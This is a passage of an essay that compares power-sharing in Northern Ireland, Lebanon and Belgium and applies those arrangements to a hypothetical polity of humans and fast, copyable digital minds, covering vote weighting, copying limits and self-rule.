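A human party could exploit this while appearing reasonable. If it asked for a fortnight to consult its members, the digital side would spend half a human lifetime under a law it hated. In Belfast, the draft ban on chains of petitions just keeps scheduling orderly. It would matter far more in the model polity, where three petitions in a row would mean six weeks of waiting for the humans and more than a century for the digital minds.

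Bargaining theory suggests how much this could be worth. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns to propose how to divide something, and delay reduces its value to both. When offers follow one another quickly, the human side's share approaches

r_D / (r_H + r_D)

where r_H and r_D are the rates, per calendar year, at which delay eats into the value for the human and the digital side. Suppose both sides discount the future by 3% for each year they experience. Then r_H is 0.03 and r_D is 30, and humans get 30/30.03 of whatever is at stake, or 99.9%. The digital side concedes almost everything because it cannot bear to wait for more.

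That figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. The model assumes that neither side gets anything until they agree, that each knows how impatient the other is, and that digital citizens discount by experienced time. But an emulation of a grandmother may care about how her human grandchildren are doing in ten calendar years, however long those years feel to her. Delay also does not hurt digital citizens who like the law as it stands. The thousandfold burden falls on fast minds that want the law changed, so it worsens the bias towards existing law in exactly the cases where digital citizens lack a right.

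Speed would also help the digital parties. In those 14 days they would have 38 years to study the bill, rehearse the debate and draft as many amendments as they liked. Their human colleagues would return from a weekend to find several years' worth of paperwork. A joint office would suffer badly, because the human First Minister could delay every decision by sleeping, and the digital deputy could make the First Minister's signature meaningless by presenting more documents than a human could read.

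The model polity could require digital ministers to run at human speed during official business. That would make the joint office workable, but their voters would still be living a thousand times faster and might replace a minister who seemed to have said nothing for decades. Deadlines would help more. If a petition lapsed after two days unless a court upheld it, the longest wait would be about five and a half subjective years. A court could also freeze irreversible acts, especially deletion, while a dispute was pending, so that the delaying party would no longer get the full benefit of the old law.

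Digital citizens might also slow themselves down, or pause until the vote. A citizen who pauses during a three-year collapse would not experience it as 3,000 years. But a paused citizen cannot campaign or earn a living, and has to trust others to restart it.

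## Proportional shares and fixed quotas: Lebanon

In Northern Ireland, a bloc that wins more votes can expect more ministries. Lebanon sets the shares in advance, giving Christians and Muslims half the seats in parliament each, whatever their numbers in the population. Lijphart counted both methods as proportionality, and he saw equal shares for unequal segments as a way to protect the smaller one. A *floating share* follows current numbers, while a *fixed quota* stays the same until politicians agree to change it. Human populations change slowly, so the two can give similar results for decades, but they would diverge within a year or two if the members of one segment could copy themselves.

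### A ratio from 1932

French officials conducted Lebanon's last census in 1932, under a League of Nations mandate, and reported a slim Christian majority. The largest sect was the Maronites, who belong to an Eastern church in communion with Rome, followed by Sunni and Shia Muslims. The majority depended partly on whom the officials counted. The political scientist Rania Maktabi re-examined the census in 1999 and showed that they had included many emigrants, most of them Christian.

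At independence in 1943, the Maronite president and the Sunni prime minister agreed on an unwritten National Pact. The president would always be a Maronite and the prime minister a Sunni, and it soon became custom for the speaker of parliament to be a Shia. Parliament had six Christians for every five Muslims, so its size was always a multiple of 11, with 55 seats in 1943 and 99 from 1960.

Muslims had larger families and Christians emigrated more, and by the 1970s most observers thought Muslims were the majority. The Pact had no procedure for revising the ratio. The ratio lasted until 1989, when members of the old parliament met in the Saudi city of Taif to negotiate an end to a civil war. The Taif Agreement gave Christians and Muslims half the seats each and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. Since 1992 parliament has had 128 seats. Maronites have 34, Sunnis and Shias have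 27 each, and the other 40 go to smaller groups, including the Druze, who count as Muslims for this purpose. The agreement described the quotas as temporary, and the constitution calls for a national committee to plan their abolition, but nobody has ever set one up.

The quotas restrict who can stand for each seat, but voters of every sect in a district vote for all its seats. In autumn 2026, as Kamal Dhebian reported in *تحضيرات للانتخابات الفرعيّة في البقاع الغربي*, officials were preparing a by-election in West Bekaa, where a member had died. Only Greek Orthodox candidates can run for his seat, but most of the district's voters are Muslims. Christian politicians have long complained that Muslims choose many of their representatives. A bill to let each sect elect its own members gained support in 2013 but never became law. In the model polity, a shared electorate would let the human majority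 choose the digital members as well. The calculations below therefore assume that humans and digital citizens each elect their own half.

### The quotas and the civil war

The war of 1975 to 1990 killed perhaps 150,000 people, and scholars still disagree about how much the quotas were to blame. Michael Hudson, an American political scientist, argued in 1976 that the formula could not adapt to social change, especially to the growing numbers and demands of poorer Muslims. The alliance of leftist and mostly Muslim parties that fought in the war's first years did call for an end to sect quotas.

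Others blame outsiders for the civil war. The Lebanese newspaper publisher Ghassan Tueni called it a war that Lebanese fought for other people. The Palestine Liberation Organization moved its main forces to Lebanon after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971, and Israel struck back at them there. The war began with clashes between Palestinians and a Christian militia. Syria sent its army in 1976, and Israel invaded in 1978 and again in 1982. Most Palestinian refugees were not citizens and had no share in the formula, so no ratio of seats could have met their demands. A dispute over the six-to-five ratio also does not explain some of the worst fighting of the later years, which was between Shia groups in 1988 and between Christian groups in 1990.

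Lijphart, who had treated Lebanon as a success for its first three decades, thought outside pressure did most of the damage, but he also criticised the rigid ratio. That seems about right. The quota gave Muslims a standing grievance, and they could legally change it only with the consent of the Christians who benefited. Foreign armies and armed refugees then made a long war possible. The quota's design looks worst at the end, because it took fifteen years of fighting to remove a Christian lead of 54 seats to 45.

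### Jobs, vacancies and collapse

Most estimates now put Christians at about a third of Lebanese citizens, which means they have roughly twice as many seats per head as Muslims. Few politicians want a new census, which would put an official figure on this gap.

Lebanese politicians still worry about the relative size of the sects, even though under the quota a sect gains no seats by growing. A decree in 1994 naturalised more than 150,000 people, most of them Muslims, and a Maronite organisation challenged it in court. Lebanese women still cannot pass their nationality to their children, and opponents of changing that law often cite the balance between the sects. If the population gap between Muslims and Christians became wide enough, Muslims might refuse to go on accepting half the seats, so Christian leaders have reason to resist any measure that widens it.

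The quotas have also spread beyond the offices named in law. Since Taif, the constitution has required a balance between Christians and Muslims only in the top grade of the civil service, but party leaders demand it in lower grades too. In the late 2010s, people who had passed an examination to become forest guards could not take up their posts because too few were Christian. In 2020 a prime minister-designate gave up trying to form a government after the two main Shia parties insisted on keeping the finance ministry, which no written rule reserves for Shias. Melani Cammett's *Compassionate Communalism* (2014) documents how sectarian parties run clinics and schools and favour their supporters when providing services. Politicians hand out jobs in countries without quotas too, but a quota settles which jobs each leader can hand out and makes an applicant's sect as useful as his qualifications.

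Lebanon had no president for about five of the 17 years before January 2025. The longest gaps were from 2014 to 2016 and from 2022 to 2025. Parliament elects the president, and by established practice two-thirds of its members must be present, so 43 members can prevent a vote by staying away. This rule could cause deadlock even in a country without sects. Reserving the presidency for Maronites makes deadlock worse in one respect, because it gives rival Maronites a strong reason to hold out and prevents parliament from choosing a compromise candidate from another sect. The last vacancy ended after Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the armed Shia party allied with Iran, and foreign governments had pressed members to elect the army commander, Joseph Aoun.

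In October 2019 a plan to tax WhatsApp calls set off protests across the country. Protesters from every sect demanded that all the party leaders step down, including their own. The financial system was already failing. For years the central bank had paid high interest to attract dollars, which it used to support the currency and fund the state's deficits. When new deposits slowed, it could not pay. The government defaulted in March 2020, and the Lebanese pound eventually lost more than 98% of its value.

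Sect quotas probably weakened accountability for that scheme, though they did not create it. All the main sectarian parties had spent long periods in government, and each could count on its share of offices after the next election, so none had much reason to expose the others. Voters who blamed them all had few promising alternatives. Civil-society candidates ran in most districts in 2018 but won only one seat, though independents from the protest movement did better in 2022. The quotas do not fully explain the crisis, since countries with ordinary party politics have also ruined their banks, and the war in neighbouring Syria hurt Lebanon's trade and brought in more than a million refugees.

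### The election of 2026

Lebanon was due to elect a new parliament in May 2026. On 9 March, a week after a new war began between Israel and Hezbollah, parliament extended its own term by two years. AFP's *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026) reports that Israeli warplanes were flying over the nearby suburbs as members met. Yeniçağ's *Lübnan'da seçimlere savaş engeli* gives the result as 76 votes to 41, with four abstentions. Samir Geagea's party, the Lebanese Forces, had proposed a six-month delay instead, and he accused some parties of clinging to power (Outlook India's *Lebanon Extends Parliament Term by Two Years*).

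The war was a serious reason to postpone the election, as hundreds of thousands of people had fled their homes, but it was probably not the only reason. According to AFP, opponents of Hezbollah had sought a postponement, with American encouragement, before the war began. Parliament had also postponed elections in 2013, 2014 and 2017, when Lebanon was not itself at war, so the Lebanese elected no parliament between 2009 and 2018.

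The date of the next election was still disputed in the autumn. A parliamentary subcommittee took up draft electoral laws on 5 October, while critics accused its chairman of distracting attention from Hezbollah's weapons (Naharnet's *Bou Saab after electoral law session* (2026)). Two days later, Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) described talk of extending parliament's term again, to 2030, but found no decision or agreement to do so. By early December the cabinet had approved an amendment to the electoral law, but a quota for women still depended on parliament, as Khalifa (2026) reported in *موافقة حكومية على تعديل قانون الانتخابات*.

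Fixed shares between sects make cancelling elections less damaging for politicians, although they do not require anyone to cancel them. Because the balance between Christians and Muslims is the same after every election, a missed election affects only which parties and people hold each sect's seats.

### How many voters is one mind?

Both kinds of share assume that someone can count the citizens. Officials in 1932 had to decide whether to count a Maronite who had moved to Brazil, but they had no doubt that he was a single person. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) question whether anyone could know that about a digital mind. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's account of political personhood, under which a person is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both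 capacities even if it felt nothing, though they do not think any current system has them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the idea that artificial persons should have the same rights as humans, on the same terms. An artificial person might split into any number of duplicates, merge them again, or restore itself from an old copy, but "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are separate and stay that way. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes such a being should have in a fair election, but offer no number because they doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons it is. They also leave open whether humans and artificial persons would live under one constitution or deal with each other as two peoples.

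The simplest rule for the model polity would be to give a vote to every digital mind running on election day. Under floating shares, digital citizens could then win seats by copying themselves. They start with 4 million of the 14 million votes, and about 200,000 copies would bring their parties one more seat. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI person who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. In the model polity, those duplicates would add almost five seats.

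Schwitzgebel finds a limit of one copy per mind per year far too loose, because the population could still double every year and grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Under this limit, the model polity's digital citizens would outnumber its humans during the second year and pass the later state's figure of 40 million during the fourth. Lebanon's Christians took most of a century to fall from about half the population to about a third. The model polity's humans would undergo the same decline in the year after the two groups became equal.

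Copying would also change politics inside the digital camp. The digital hard-liners have 12 seats to the moderates' 17. If each hard-line voter made one copy and the moderates' voters made none, the hard-liners would become the larger party without persuading anybody. The moderates could anticipate this and start copying too. Humans might also commission digital minds that favour human parties. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn of minds that anyone could mass-produce to support any cause, and conclude that society must then either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds.

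Two digital citizens who merged would have one vote instead of two, so their party would want them to stay separate, or at least to delay merging until after the election.

Equal payments to citizens from a fixed budget have the same problem, because every new copy reduces everyone's payment. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a universal basic income could fall below what a human needs to live on and approach the much lower cost of running a digital mind.

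### An equal split

Suppose the model polity copies Taif and gives humans and digital citizens 50 seats each. At the start, each seat represents 200,000 humans or 80,000 digital citizens, so a digital vote is worth 2.5 human votes. In the later state, each digital seat represents 800,000 citizens, and a human vote is worth four digital ones. Each side would at some point have good reason to call the arrangement unfair, and neither would be likely to give it up while it favored them.

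In return, copying no longer takes seats from the other side. If the parties keep their relative strength within each camp, the human hard-liners have 28 seats, the human moderates 22, the digital moderates 29 and the digital hard-liners 21, both at the start and in the later state. The moderates of the two camps together have 51 seats and can govern, which they could not do with 48 under floating shares. This majority depends on the invented numbers, in which the digital camp is the more moderate of the two and the equal split gives it more weight.

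The race to copy would continue within the digital half, however. If the hard-liners' voters doubled and the moderates' did not, the hard-liners would hold 29 digital seats and the moderates 21, and the combined total for moderates from both camps would fall to 43. An equal split spares officials from comparing the number of digital minds with the number of humans, but they would still have to count digital voters to divide the digital seats.

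Lebanon's experience suggests that a constitution should include a procedure for revising the shares before anyone needs one. It could, for example, allocate seats in proportion to population but guarantee each side at least 35. Digital citizens would start with 35 seats, gain more once their population passed about 5.4 million, and reach their maximum of 65 at about 18.6 million. Further copying would then gain them no seats, but between those two figures the reward for copying would be as strong as before.

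### Limiting the creation of minds

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Some would make enormous numbers of children they could not support, and society would probably restrict reproduction. It might require parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs, or ration permits.

A bond stops people from creating minds they cannot afford, but a rich creator could post a million bonds and gain a million allied voters. Permits limit the number of new minds directly. If the human electorate grew by 1% a year, the state could keep the balance between the segments by issuing permits for 40,000 additional digital citizens in the first year.

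Someone would have to set that number. The human majority could set it at zero at the start, and a later digital majority could abolish the limit. If both segments had to agree to any change, the existing number would remain in force whenever they disagreed, which would favour existing law, as in Northern Ireland. Digital citizens might also see a permit system as a restriction on having a family, since copying may be the closest thing they have to it.

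Enforcement would be intrusive because illegal digital minds would be easier to hide than illegal human children. A million of these minds might fit in a warehouse. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the state would need to know what happens on any hardware that can run a mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest using a digital inspector that reports only whether it has found a crime and then erases its memory of everything else. This might protect privacy if both segments trusted the inspector's design.

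The state would then have to decide what to do with the illegal minds it found. Giving them full voting rights would let the crime succeed. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about democracy among emulated people, predicted either a huge majority of copies without votes or an underworld that the state would suppress brutally. Another proposed transferring the offender's rights to the illegal copy. Critics replied that an emulation might not care which of the two it was, and that a hundred copies could hardly live on a hundredth of one person's property each.

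### Sharing one vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. If a digital citizen made nine copies, each of the ten minds would have a tenth of a vote. Copying before an election and merging afterwards would then gain no extra votes.

A contributor to *Ideas wanted* proposed a stricter version, in which total voting power never changes. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who creates a new person, whether electronic or "flesh", splits their voting power with that person. If copies begin with their originals' opinions, the balance between parties shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

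Making copies share a vote would disadvantage digital citizens. If the 36 million additional citizens of the later state are all copies of the first 4 million, or copies of those copies, the 40 million digital citizens have only 4 million votes between them. Their parties still hold 29 seats, and each digital citizen has a tenth of a human's vote. The rule therefore turns a share that varies with population into a fixed quota, which gives the digital majority fewer seats than an equal split would.

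The fairness of the rule depends on how long copies remain alike. Schwitzgebel describes an AI scientist, Shriya, who duplicates herself. One Shriya keeps working in the laboratory while the other stays at home with a child, and over the years they become different people. Giving them a single shared vote is easy to defend on the first day but much harder to defend after twenty years.

The state could give each copy a full vote after a waiting period. Schwitzgebel mentions seven years, which he calls a typical wait before an immigrant can apply for citizenship, but he expects political chaos after a few elections. In the model polity with annual doubling, digital voters would outnumber humans during the ninth year instead of the second. Seven years would also feel like 7,000 to a mind running a thousand times as fast as a human. Alternatively, copies could earn a vote by showing that they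 had diverged. Some of the forum's contributors thought a creator could easily game this test by designing minds that pass it but vote as a bloc.

It is also not always clear what counts as a copy. A creator could alter a duplicate slightly and call it a child. Schwitzgebel sees duplication as one end of a range of ways to make a new AI person, with the slow raising of an infant mind at the other. If vote sharing applies only to exact copies, creators will avoid making them. If it applies to all descendants, equal treatment would require human parents to lose part of their vote when their children come of age. And if a company makes the mind, there may be no creator with a vote to share.

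If the voting power of lost copies returned to the survivors, a digital citizen could regain a full vote by deleting its duplicates. To avoid giving citizens a political reason to kill their copies, the constitution would need to let the lost share lapse or pass to somebody else.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Schwitzgebel's *Debatable AI Persons* discusses a proposal to give minds of uncertain moral status rights in proportion to the probability that they deserve them. If people have good reason to think there is a 15% chance that an AI system deserves the full rights of a person, the system might receive 15% of each right that can come in degrees, including a vote worth 15% of a human's.

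With that weight, the 4 million digital citizens would count as 600,000 voters and win about six seats. In the later state, they would count as 6 million and win 37 or 38. Under annual doubling, they would pass the humans in voting power during the fifth year. Any fixed weight *w* delays that moment by the same number of doublings, whatever the starting population:

extra doublings = log₂(1/*w*)

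For a weight of 15%, this is about 2.7, so it gives humans less than three more years. Even a weight of 1% would give them only about six and a half. Lowering the value of each vote works poorly against a population that can grow exponentially.

| Rule | Digital seats at the start | Digital seats in the later state | Digital votes needed to equal one human vote in the later state |
|---|---|---|---|
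| One running mind, one vote | 29 | 80 | 1 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 4 |
| Copies share a vote | 29 | 29 | 10 |
| Votes weighted at 15% | 6 | 37 or 38 | 6.7 |

Schwitzgebel does not recommend the scheme. He says it oppresses the minds if they are persons, and that they can still swing elections if they are numerous. People would also struggle to agree on or justify any exact percentage. Humans would gain seats by keeping the figure low, so their estimates would not be impartial. The scheme makes little sense in the model polity, which assumes that digital citizens are persons, so the correct weight would be 100%.

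He prefers "patchy" rights, meaning full rights in some areas and none in others, though he would rather people did not create such doubtful cases at all. He thinks withholding votes and reproduction might be easier to defend than withholding speech or protection from murder. This might be a reasonable policy for a state unsure about its machines, but it is not power-sharing, because a segment without votes has no share of power to protect.

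Some people would weight votes by speed as well. A four-year term would feel like forty years to a mind that runs ten times as fast as a human, and one participant in *Ideas wanted* asked whether such a mind should have ten times the voting power. Another pointed out that if money can buy speed, weighting votes by speed would give the rich more power.

### The objection from equality

Democrats usually hold that citizens should have equal votes because they are equals, whatever their abilities or origins. On this view, giving a copy a tenth of a vote makes it a lesser citizen because of how it came into being. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a further argument against weighting votes by confidence that the voter is a person. Rawls based equality on having certain capacities at all, and did not grant more standing to people who have more of them. They add that examining a prospective citizen's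 mind before granting citizenship would be insulting, even if almost everyone passed. They are objecting to a test for sentience, but a vote that depended on an official estimate of the voter's personhood would repeat the insult at every election.

Shulman and Bostrom reply by asking whether humans would accept the rule for themselves. If humans could make unlimited duplicates of themselves, they would probably change the constitution so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". A rule that humans would accept if they could copy themselves may be acceptable for digital minds, who actually can. Bostrom and Shulman add that two beings can have the same moral status without being owed the same treatment in every respect. They compare limits on superhuman abilities to campaign finance laws, which restrict what billionaires can do with their money.

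This answer is a good defence of limits on creation and, to some extent, of vote-sharing, because equal votes are worth little if one citizen can buy a million of them. It does not justify confidence weighting, which depends on doubts about what someone is rather than on what they can do. No human would accept 15% of a vote because their neighbours were unsure about their inner life.

It also works less well for copies than for their creators. The creator chose to duplicate and can fairly bear the consequences, but the copy had no such choice and still gets only a tenth of a vote. Permits avoid this unfairness because they restrict the creator and leave every citizen with a whole vote. But some people may make copies illegally, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the reason for making them. The copies would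 then lose part of their vote because of someone else's offence.

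## Self-rule for each group: Belgium

Vetoes and quotas divide power within a common government. Segmental autonomy, the last of Lijphart's four tools, leaves that government with less to decide. If each group runs its own schools, for example, they don't have to agree on what to teach. Belgium has gone further with segmental autonomy than almost any other democracy. About 6.8 million of its 11.8 million people live in Dutch-speaking Flanders, in the north, and 3.7 million in Wallonia, in the south, where most people speak French. Brussels, with 1.25 million, is officially bilingual, but far more of its residents use French than Dutch.

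Belgium, like Lebanon, stopped holding an awkward census. Brussels lies north of the language border and was once a mainly Dutch-speaking city, but French became the main language after the city became the capital. According to Forum of Federations' *Kingdom of Belgium*, a language census every ten years determined the border. French had the higher status, so the censuses kept moving the border north. Dutch speakers demanded a permanent line, and parliament fixed one in 1963 that has not moved since.

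### Regions and Communities

Belgium has two overlapping kinds of self-governing unit. Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, an English text of the constitution, lists three Regions and three Communities.

| Level | What defines it | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal state | The whole country | Defence, justice, most of social security, nuclear power, the main electricity grid |
| Flemish, Walloon and Brussels Regions | Territory | Economic development, housing, planning, environment, local transport, local energy networks |
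| Flemish, French and German-speaking Communities | Language | Schools, culture, youth protection, parts of health and welfare |

The two kinds exist because Flemish politicians mainly wanted control over language and culture, while Walloons, whose coal and steel industries were in decline, wanted control over economic policy. Flanders has since merged its two sets of institutions into one parliament and one government.

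Outside Brussels, a resident's address determines which Community provides the local school. In Brussels, the Flemish and French Communities both operate, and their laws apply to institutions that belong exclusively to one Community, not to residents themselves. A family can send one child to a Dutch-language school and another to a French-language one without registering as a member of either Community. The Brussels Region decides whether either school can construct a new building.

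Federal law does not generally override the laws of Regions and Communities, and each level has exclusive power over most of its subjects. A Constitutional Court with six Dutch-speaking and six French-speaking judges settles disputes about who may decide what. Such disputes are hardest when an activity in one place affects people in another. For example, the capital's main airport is in Flanders, the federal government sets the flight paths, and the Brussels Region fines airlines whose planes exceed its noise limits. Politicians have been arguing about these flights for more than twenty years.

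### Dividing the money

The Regions raise part of their revenue through a surcharge on the federal income tax and taxes such as inheritance duty. The Communities depend mainly on shares of federal revenue. Much of each Community's share is based on its number of pupils, and another part on the income tax its population pays. Because residents of Brussels do not belong to a Community, the law counts 80% of the city's income tax as French-speaking and 20% as Flemish. For the same reason, the Communities levy almost no taxes, although the constitution allows them to.

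A Region whose residents pay less income tax than the national average also receives a federal payment, which is roughly

payment = 0.8 × *V* × (*p* − *t*)

where *V* is a pool of money that the law defines, *p* is the Region's share of the population and *t* is its share of income tax. The payment makes up most of the difference between a poor Region's share of taxpayers' money and its share of people. Flemish politicians have long complained about the cost of supporting Wallonia, and a separate transitional payment that softened the last reform is now shrinking year by year.

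### Safeguards at the centre

The federal cabinet has at most fifteen members and, with the possible exception of the prime minister, equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers. This favours French speakers, who are about 40% of the population. The Brussels government instead favours Dutch speakers, by giving them two of the four ministries below the minister-president.

Changes to the powers or funding of the Communities and Regions usually require a *special law*, which needs a majority of the votes cast in each language group, with a majority of that group present, and two thirds of all votes cast. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2010) recorded 88 members in its Dutch group and 62 in its French group after that year's election. If all of them voted, a special law needed at least 45 votes from the Dutch group, 32 from the French group and 100 in total.

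In the model polity, the same rule would require 36 of the 71 human members, 15 of the 29 digital members and 67 votes in total. The guarantee against deletion would fail, although its 60 votes are enough under Northern Ireland's weighted majority.

The *alarm bell* covers ordinary bills. If three quarters of a language group sign a motion stating that a bill could gravely damage relations between the Communities, parliament suspends the bill and the cabinet has thirty days to give its opinion. An ordinary majority can then still pass the bill. Each group can use the procedure only once per bill, and never against a budget or a special law. The alarm bell only delays a bill, but it sends the dispute to a cabinet where the two sides are equal. The Belgian civic-education group CPCP (2008) points out that if ministers cannot agree, the government may resign and early elections may follow.

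French speakers used the alarm bell in both of the well-known cases. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives (1991) lists a motion of 4 July 1985 against a bill to merge a business school in Limburg into the province's university centre. Ministers gave their opinion on 31 July. Wasaweb's *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010) reports the other case, on 29 April 2010, when Flemish parties wanted to split the electoral district of Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde. The district joined Brussels to its Dutch-speaking surroundings and let French speakers in the suburbs vote for Brussels politicians. The government had already fallen over the issue that month, so there was no functioning coalition to mediate, and the bill to split the district lapsed when parliament dissolved.

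Such rare use, compared with Northern Ireland's 115 petitions in one term, may reflect the high threshold as well as restraint. Three quarters of a language group must sign, so a party with a grievance normally needs its rivals' signatures too. In the model polity, the same threshold would require 22 of the 29 digital members at the start, or 15 of the 20 human members in the later state, and neither group's larger party could reach it alone. Belgian politicians also have other ways to delay bills. One parliament can suspend another's bill by declaring a conflict of interest, and four French- and German-speaking assemblies did so in turn from 2007, delaying the Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde bill for more than two years.

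### Six reforms and some long waits

Belgium was a unitary state until 1970. Six rounds of reform then moved power away from the centre.

| Reform | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Cultural communities, the principle of Regions, the equal cabinet and the alarm bell |
| 1980 | Wider Community powers over health and welfare, and working Flemish and Walloon Regions |
| 1988–89 | Education goes to the Communities, and Brussels gets its own regional institutions |
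| 1993 | Belgium officially becomes a federal state |
| 2001 | Agriculture, foreign trade and local government law go to the Regions |
| 2011–14 | Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde splits, and family allowances, parts of health care and more tax powers leave the centre |

The next change may be to abolish the Senate, whose members now come mostly from the Community and Regional parliaments. *La suppression du Sénat ne nécessitera-t-elle vraiment que huit votes ?* (Istasse, 2026) describes a first committee vote on 30 March. Prime Minister Bart De Wever said eight votes would be needed in total.

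Belgium took 541 days to form a federal government after the June 2010 election, 494 days after the May 2019 election and 239 days after the June 2024 election. State reform and the fate of Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde dominated the first negotiations. In the second, the largest Flemish party and the largest French-speaking party disagreed about economic policy as well as how the state should be organised, and the pandemic interrupted the talks.

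Brussels then took even longer to form its regional government. When the wait equalled the federal record of 541 days, the citizens' group Respect Brussels held a demonstration, according to Belga's *Brussels equals government formation record amid protests against continuing deadlock*. Seven parties agreed to form a government in February 2026, after 613 days. Until then, a caretaker government with little power over the budget ran the heavily indebted Region. Euronews (2026) reports that it put investment projects on hold and froze subsidies to charities and cultural organisations.

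The Brussels parliament has 72 French-speaking and 17 Dutch-speaking members, and a government normally needs a majority of both groups. Brussels Signal's *Brussels agrees on government after 613 days of deadlock* (2026) reports that the new coalition has 46 French-speaking seats and nine Dutch-speaking ones. Nine is the minimum, so the coalition needed the only Flemish Christian Democrat in the 89-seat parliament. Belga's *Brussels coalition talks resume as seven parties seek breakthrough* blames much of the earlier deadlock on Anders, a Flemish liberal party with two seats. Anders had refused to negotiate without the Flemish nationalist N-VA, and the French-speaking Socialists refused to govern with the N-VA. The parties also had to find a way to balance the budget, but the double majority allowed a very small party to delay the formation of a government.

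### Did devolution calm the conflict?

Hardly anyone has died in Belgium's language conflict. Its best-known victim is Jacques Georgin, a French-speaking activist who died in 1970 after a fight with Flemish militants while he was putting up posters. Twenty years earlier, gendarmes had killed four people near Liège at a protest against the return of King Leopold III, an issue that also divided north from south. Since the conflict was already mostly peaceful before the first reform, devolution cannot be the only reason so few people have died.

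The strongest evidence for self-rule comes from education. In 1968 a Flemish campaign to expel the French-speaking half of the University of Leuven from its Dutch-speaking town brought down the national government. The university split in two, and the French-speaking half built a new town. Now that each Community runs its own schools and universities, a quarrel in one of them is much less likely to bring down a federal cabinet. Devolution also made the long waits for a federal government bearable. During the 541 days without one, the Communities still paid teachers and the Regions still ran buses. That may have made the parties less eager to settle, because voters hardly noticed the difference.

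Critics reply that Belgian politicians now have little reason to care what people in the other language group think. The Christian Democrats split by language in 1968, the Liberals in 1972 and the Socialists in 1978. A voter in Ghent cannot vote for or against the French-speaking parties, although their ministers fill about half of the cabinet. As the federal government gives up more powers, the parties also have less to trade with each other. For example, a federal minister who no longer controls schools cannot offer to fund them in return for a concession on pensions.

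The parties split before the largest transfers of power, so devolution probably did not cause the split, although it gave them no reason to reunite. Support for separatist parties is hard to interpret. N-VA and the harder-line Vlaams Belang, which both favour an independent Flanders, together won exactly half the seats in the Flemish Parliament in 2024, but N-VA's De Wever later became prime minister of Belgium.

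The legal scholars Goossens and Decock think Belgium's complex institutions seem to be reaching their limits, partly because forming a federal government takes so long. Self-rule appears to have ended some quarrels about schools and culture, but Belgians kept arguing about money, boundaries and who should run the federal government. Nobody can show that the conflict would have been worse without self-rule, because there is no Belgium that stayed unitary to compare with.

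### Self-rule without territory

A digital citizen might run in one data centre in the morning and another in the afternoon, with backups in a third, so a Belgian-style Region, which governs a fixed territory, would not suit digital citizens. The model polity could set aside a district of data centres as digital territory. The district's government would then have physical territory to govern, including the buildings where its citizens ran. But the district would concentrate those citizens where one attack or power failure could reach them all, and it could not protect any who ran elsewhere.

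Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, two Austrian socialists, worked out an alternative for the Habsburg Empire, where Germans, Czechs and others often lived in the same towns. Renner proposed in 1899 that nations should resemble churches, which govern their members wherever they live, and Bauer developed the idea in 1907. Every adult would declare a nationality, and each nation would become a legal corporation with an elected council. It could run schools and cultural institutions and tax its members to pay for them. Territorial authorities would still manage what neighbours have to share, such as roads.

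The empire collapsed before anyone tried the full scheme, but Estonia adopted something similar in 1925. A minority with at least 3,000 registered adults could elect a council to run its schools and cultural affairs, partly with taxes on its members. The German and Jewish minorities did so, and their councils lasted until the Soviet takeover in 1940. Russians and Swedes, who were more concentrated in particular districts, could rely on local government instead and never set up councils. Autonomy by personal membership seems most useful to people too scattered to control a local government, and digital citizens would be more scattered than any human minority.

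Belgium's arrangement for Brussels would avoid the need for a register of each Community's members. A digital academy would follow the digital Community's rules because of what it does, and a human who enrolled there would have to accept those rules. Officials would not need to decide whether a particular mind counted as digital. But a Community without registered members can't easily tax anyone, as the Belgian Communities have found, so it would depend on grants from the common government. The model polity would have to choose between a register and a negotiated ratio like Belgium's 80 to 20.

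Grants would also revive the incentive to make copies. Suppose the two camps each pay half of all income tax and share a pool of 100 billion crowns under the Belgian formula. Humans are initially 71.4% of the population, so they receive a grant of about 17 billion. If digital citizens then copy themselves until there are 16 million of them, and the copies earn only enough to pay for their electricity, the digital camp still pays half of the tax but has 61.5% of the population. It now receives about 9 billion because copying has lowered its average income. A fixed ratio would remove this reward, but it would leave the copies' schools short of money.

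### Separable and shared powers

Some of the powers that digital citizens would want mainly affect themselves and are easy to separate, but others affect everyone.

| Power | Who could exercise it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digital education and culture | Digital citizens, above a common minimum | Mostly affects digital citizens |
| Disputes over merging, backups or shared memories | Digital courts | Both parties are usually digital |
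| Energy | Both camps together | Homes and data centres use the same grid |
| Computing hardware | Both camps together | It runs human businesses as well as digital minds |
| Security | Both camps together | An attack on one system can spread to others |
| Creation of new minds | Both camps together | It changes votes, budgets and demand for power |

Even education is not purely internal. Belgium's federal government still decides when compulsory schooling starts and ends, sets minimum standards for diplomas and handles teachers' pensions. In the model polity, the common minimum would also need to cover the more alarming possibility that a digital school might teach by editing its pupils. Bostrom and Shulman worry that minds could be pressured to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction, which could lead each side to demand ever stronger commitment. A digital Community under the hard-liners could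 use such editing to produce very reliable hard-line voters. As one safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind review the changes and veto them. A common law could require this, but it would not protect a pupil whose school had also edited the saved version.

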